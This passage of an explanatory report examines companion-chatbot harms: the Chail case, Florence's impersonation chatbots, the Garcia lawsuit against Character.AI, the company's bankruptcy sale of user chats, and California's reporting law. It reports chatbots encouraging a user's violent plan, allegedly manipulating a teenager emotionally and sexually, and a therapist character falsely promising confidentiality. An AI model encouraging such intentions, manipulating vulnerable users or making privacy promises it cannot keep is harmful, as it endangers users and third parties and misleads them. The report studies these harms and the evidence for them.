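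Two of the three psychiatrists who gave evidence thought the chatbot might have strengthened Chail's resolve. Dr Brown, who was treating him, believed that it appeared to have encouraged him and that his loneliness, depression and suicidal state made him especially vulnerable to this. Professor Blackwood, whom the prosecution had instructed, did not think Chail had been psychotic, but he agreed that Sarai's supportive replies might have reinforced his intentions. Hilliard recorded both opinions and did not rule on how much difference the encouragement had made.

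Chail had described hearing a female voice since childhood, and he told doctors that the voice and Sarai, his Replika chatbot, were the same person. Hilliard ruled that Chail was delusional in believing he was talking to an angel through the chatbot, and gave weight to his expectation of joining Sarai after death. Replika seems to have given his delusions a theme, but his illness may have begun before he installed the app.

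A week after Chail joined, Sarai itself brought up roleplay, asking how he felt about it and suggesting a romantic one. When he later asked whether it loved him only because of its programming, it answered that it was "a robot through and through". The next day it told him their love was real.

One of its replies also seems to have helped stop him. Chail told police two months after his arrest that he had given up because he remembered being told that his purpose was to live, and Hilliard accepted this. A researcher labelling the log would have marked the reply of 11 December as discouraging harm and the reply of 22 December as encouraging it, but could not have predicted from those labels which reply he would remember at the castle.

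Chail pleaded guilty to three offences, including attempting to injure or alarm the Queen, an offence under the Treason Act. Hilliard sentenced him to nine years in custody, starting in a high-security psychiatric hospital, and a further five under supervision.

### Chatbots that impersonated a stalker's victim

For 16 years, James Florence of Massachusetts harassed women he knew, mostly without chatbots. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Agreed Upon Statement of Facts* (2025), he admits using one woman's name, image and personal details to create at least three chatbots on two platforms between about September 2023 and July 2024. If a stranger asked where she lived, a chatbot could give her real address and invite the stranger over.

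GigaLaw's *Man Pleads Guilty to Cyberstalking Using AI Chatbots* names CrushOn.ai and JanitorAI among the platforms the defendant used. Both let users write their own characters, including sexual ones.

The woman received dozens of distressing texts, emails and calls from strangers. Florence had also posted her name, image or other details on at least 15 websites, so it is unclear how many of the strangers had talked to the chatbot impersonating her.

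He pleaded guilty in April 2025 to seven counts of cyberstalking and one of possessing child sexual abuse material, and a judge sentenced him to nine years in prison that July. The chatbots were a small part of the conduct he was sentenced for. According to *Serial Cyberstalker Who Terrorized Women for 16 Years Sentenced to Nine Years* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, 2025), he had used more than 60 accounts on nearly 30 platforms, and strangers who had seen his posts were still threatening many of the victims.

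The chatbots in this case were working correctly when they played the character Florence had written, so tests for sycophancy or manipulation would not have flagged them. The platforms could have found the problem by checking the character descriptions for details such as a real person's home address.

The other methods of studying companion apps would probably have missed this case too, because reviews, surveys, interviews and donated logs come from people who use chatbots, or from their relatives and doctors. A person can be harmed in this way without opening the app, and may not know the chatbot exists until a stranger gets in touch.

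### The lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's death

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024. Later that year his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI's maker, the company's founders and Google. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) summarises her complaint, which alleged that an emotionally manipulative chatbot had drawn her son into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts. Her claims included wrongful death and product liability, a company's legal responsibility for harm caused by a defective product.

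The company asked the court to dismiss the case on free-speech grounds. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* sets out two of the company's arguments. First, courts had repeatedly thrown out similar claims against other media, including some in which speech had allegedly led a minor to suicide. Second, a ruling for Garcia would violate other users' right to receive what the chatbots write, partly because she wanted the court to order major changes to the chatbots.

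On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead. She was ruling on a motion to dismiss, which tests whether a case could succeed if the facts alleged were true, so she did not have to decide what the chatbot had done. She wrote that the company had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech", according to Courthouse News. The company had compared its chatbots with other protected media, but she wanted to know how they were alike.

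Conway said she was "not prepared" to treat the output as speech "at this stage", according to the Free Speech Center, so the company could try again with better arguments. The title of the law firm Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) therefore overstates the ruling. Conway also allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive the chatbots' messages. She dismissed one claim, for intentionally inflicting emotional distress, Legal Newsline reports.

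*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech group FIRE, calls her analysis of the question "cursory" and points out that a defendant has no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately. The case ended before a higher court could decide whether chatbot output is protected speech.

Character.AI and Google agreed to settle Garcia's lawsuit and several others in January 2026, on terms that are not public. The court dismissed her case that October. Companies may settle to avoid legal costs or publicity, so the agreement is not an admission of fault. No jury heard the evidence, and no court ruled on whether the chatbot had contributed to Setzer's death.

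### Who started the harm and whom it reached

| Case | Who started it | Whom it reached | What the record rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chail | The user, months before he installed the app | The user, the Queen as his unharmed target, and friends and relatives who received his video | Guilty pleas and a judge's findings |
| Florence | The user, who wrote the characters | A woman the chatbots impersonated | Facts the defendant admitted |
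| Setzer | The company and its chatbot, according to the complaint | The user and his family | Allegations that no court tested |

In the first two cases, a user set out to harm someone else, but the chatbots played different roles. Sarai was mostly what the Replika taxonomy calls an enabler, because it reassured a user who had brought up the plan himself. Florence's chatbots fit none of the taxonomy's four roles well, because the person they harmed was not the one chatting with them.

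The remedies also differ. To respond better to Chail, the chatbot would have had to detect a serious threat in a conversation full of fantasy, in which he also called himself a Sith, after the villains of *Star Wars*. To prevent Florence's chatbots, platforms would have had to check what users put into a character before strangers could talk to it. If Garcia's allegations were true, the remedy would be to change how the company designed its product for children.

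The Chail and Florence cases show that users can involve companion apps in harm to other people, but not how often this happens. Some users in the delusion logs, like Chail, confided violent thoughts about others. Nobody has measured how many such users go on to act on those thoughts.

### What courts can obtain

The chat logs of people with delusions could not show what they had believed before their first message. In Chail's case, the police could build a timeline from his messages to Sarai and his purchases, internet searches, job applications, journal and video. Three psychiatrists, two of whom had treated him, also gave evidence. The court could therefore establish that he had made his plan before he began messaging Sarai.

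Searches can also reveal harm nobody has reported. Federal agents seized Florence's devices under a warrant and identified at least six more victims. They also found that he had given his own assistant on the messaging app Snapchat an avatar that looked strikingly like the woman he had impersonated.

In a civil case, each side can demand the other's internal documents and question witnesses under oath. A trial over Setzer's death could have made public what Character.AI knew about its effects on teenagers, but the parties settled. A company has the most reason to settle when its documents would look bad to a jury, so the cases that reach a verdict may not be representative of those that families bring.

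Even when a full log exists, the public sees only parts of it. Hilliard mentioned exchanges from only ten days, and prosecutors chose which messages to highlight. Lawyers also choose which messages appear in a complaint. The rest of the conversation could make a reply look better or worse.

Courts also answer different questions from researchers. Hilliard had to decide how responsible Chail was. Replika's maker was not on trial, and nobody had to determine how responsible the app was or how Sarai would have answered other users who said the same things.

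Most importantly, court cases can't show how common these harms are. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) reports that at least seven families had sued Character.AI over suicides or mental health harms. Dividing seven by the app's millions of users would not give the rate of harm, because some families never learn about the chats, others don't sue, and a lawsuit does not prove that the chatbot was to blame.

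### The sale of Character.AI

The lawsuits also hastened the company's financial decline, according to Smalley. When it filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, it put its platform and its users' chats up for sale. The chats came from more than 21 million American accounts, including more than 2.1 million registered to minors, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, adds that the data included location-related details and risk scores for users the company had flagged.

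The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected. They argued that state law barred the company from selling users' personal information, especially sensitive chats and those written by minors. They asked the court to reject the terms or at least exclude children's conversations. The original agreement neither required the buyer to keep the existing privacy protections nor limited what it could do with the data.

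The auction took place on 1 December. The company's statement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), names Smirks and Pangs Acquisition as the winner, with a bid worth more than $32 million. The bid includes $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

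Smirks and Pangs was less than three weeks old. Character.AI tried to keep the new company's backer secret but named the investment firm Octave Advisors after the judge insisted, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. In the same auction, Disney bid $20 million for a licence covering some of the technology but not users' chats.

Neither deal is final. The court will hold a hearing on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete both sales around the end of the month.

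Character.AI now states that the buyer will not receive the accounts of users under 18 or any associated data. The News International still reports that more than two million minors are among the users whose chats are being transferred. The company is better placed to know the terms, but it also has an interest in reassuring the court.

The exclusion would meet much of the states' minimum demand, but it leaves some gaps. If the company goes by users' current age, the exclusion won't cover messages that a 19-year-old wrote to a character at 15. It may also miss children who registered with an adult's date of birth, and age checks on these apps have been easy to get around.

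The sale also includes the AI models, which Character.AI trains on users' interactions, according to its own documentation. Jones argues that deleting minors' chats would not prove that the models retain no trace of them, and wants the court to pause the sale until it knows what data the models were trained on. The FTC has ordered companies to destroy models built with improperly obtained data, including in a case involving a weight-loss service for children. It is still unknown whether Setzer's conversations helped to train Character.AI's models.

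### What users agreed to

Character.AI told users in its privacy policy, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration", according to *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026). But the policy allowed the company to transfer personal information if the business was sold. The US Trustee's office, which oversees bankruptcies for the Justice Department, called the policy "ambiguous" and noted that the company had updated it in July 2026, while looking for a buyer.

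Smalley reports that when users asked if their conversations were private, the chatbot said it would not share anything without their explicit permission. In a test by two consumer groups, a character posing as a therapist promised that whatever the user shared would stay "just between you and me". A language model has no control over what a company does with its logs, so the promise gave users no protection, but someone confiding in a therapist character might well have believed it.

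Removing names would not fully protect these users. Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Smalley that months of detailed chats can identify a person without a name. She thinks customers should at least have to opt in before their data is sold. The chats presumably also contain secrets about friends, partners and relatives, who never agreed to any policy.

The company replies that it is selling a working platform to a new operator, not data to a data buyer, and that users will keep their characters and chat histories. This benefits some users. Replika users grieved when an update changed their companions, and losing a companion altogether could be worse.

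But many of the accounts belong to people who no longer use the app. Even if all 12 million of its monthly users were American and each had one account, about 9 million of the 21 million American accounts (43%) would be inactive in a given month. Their owners gain little from the transfer, so they would lose almost nothing if they had to opt in. Requiring them to opt in would also show how many people want a new company to have their chats.

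A consumer privacy ombudsman, Lucy Thomson, is advising the court on the sale. The judge can restrict what happens to the data, whatever the privacy policy allows.

### Researchers' access and California's reporting law

Researchers have lacked records like the chats for sale, which come from users who complained, users who were happy and users who got bored after a day. Unlike forum posts and lawsuits, the chats could therefore show what share of all users had encountered a given behaviour. A random sample of 1,000 accounts would give that share to within about three percentage points.

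The sale does not give researchers access to any of this. The new owner will decide who sees the logs, unless the court sets conditions. Users have not agreed to the sale or to research, but researchers could analyse a sample on the company's own systems and publish only the counts, without taking the chats away.

The under-18 exclusion makes the question more pressing because if the company deletes the minors' chats after the sale, it will protect their privacy but also destroy the best evidence of how often its characters behaved sexually towards children or encouraged self-harm. Counting these incidents before deleting the chats would preserve some of that evidence, but would require processing children's most private messages again.

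California's companion chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, requires much less. As signed in October 2025, it requires companies to report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention from 1 July 2027. They must say how many times they referred users to crisis services in the previous calendar year. They must also describe their procedures for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts, and for preventing their chatbots from discussing suicide. The reports must not identify users, and the office will publish the data online.

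A count of referrals is hard to interpret without the number of users in crisis. In the Singapore tests, companion apps referred suicidal users to help far less often than general-purpose chatbots did. A company whose chatbot fails to detect most suicidal users would report few referrals and could look safer than one whose chatbot detects them. Companies could avoid this problem by reporting how many users showed signs of suicidal thoughts and how many of those received a referral.

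The annual report also omits sexual harassment, pressure on users to stay and the reinforcement of delusions. It would not have revealed Florence's chatbots, and it does not give researchers the right to see any conversations.
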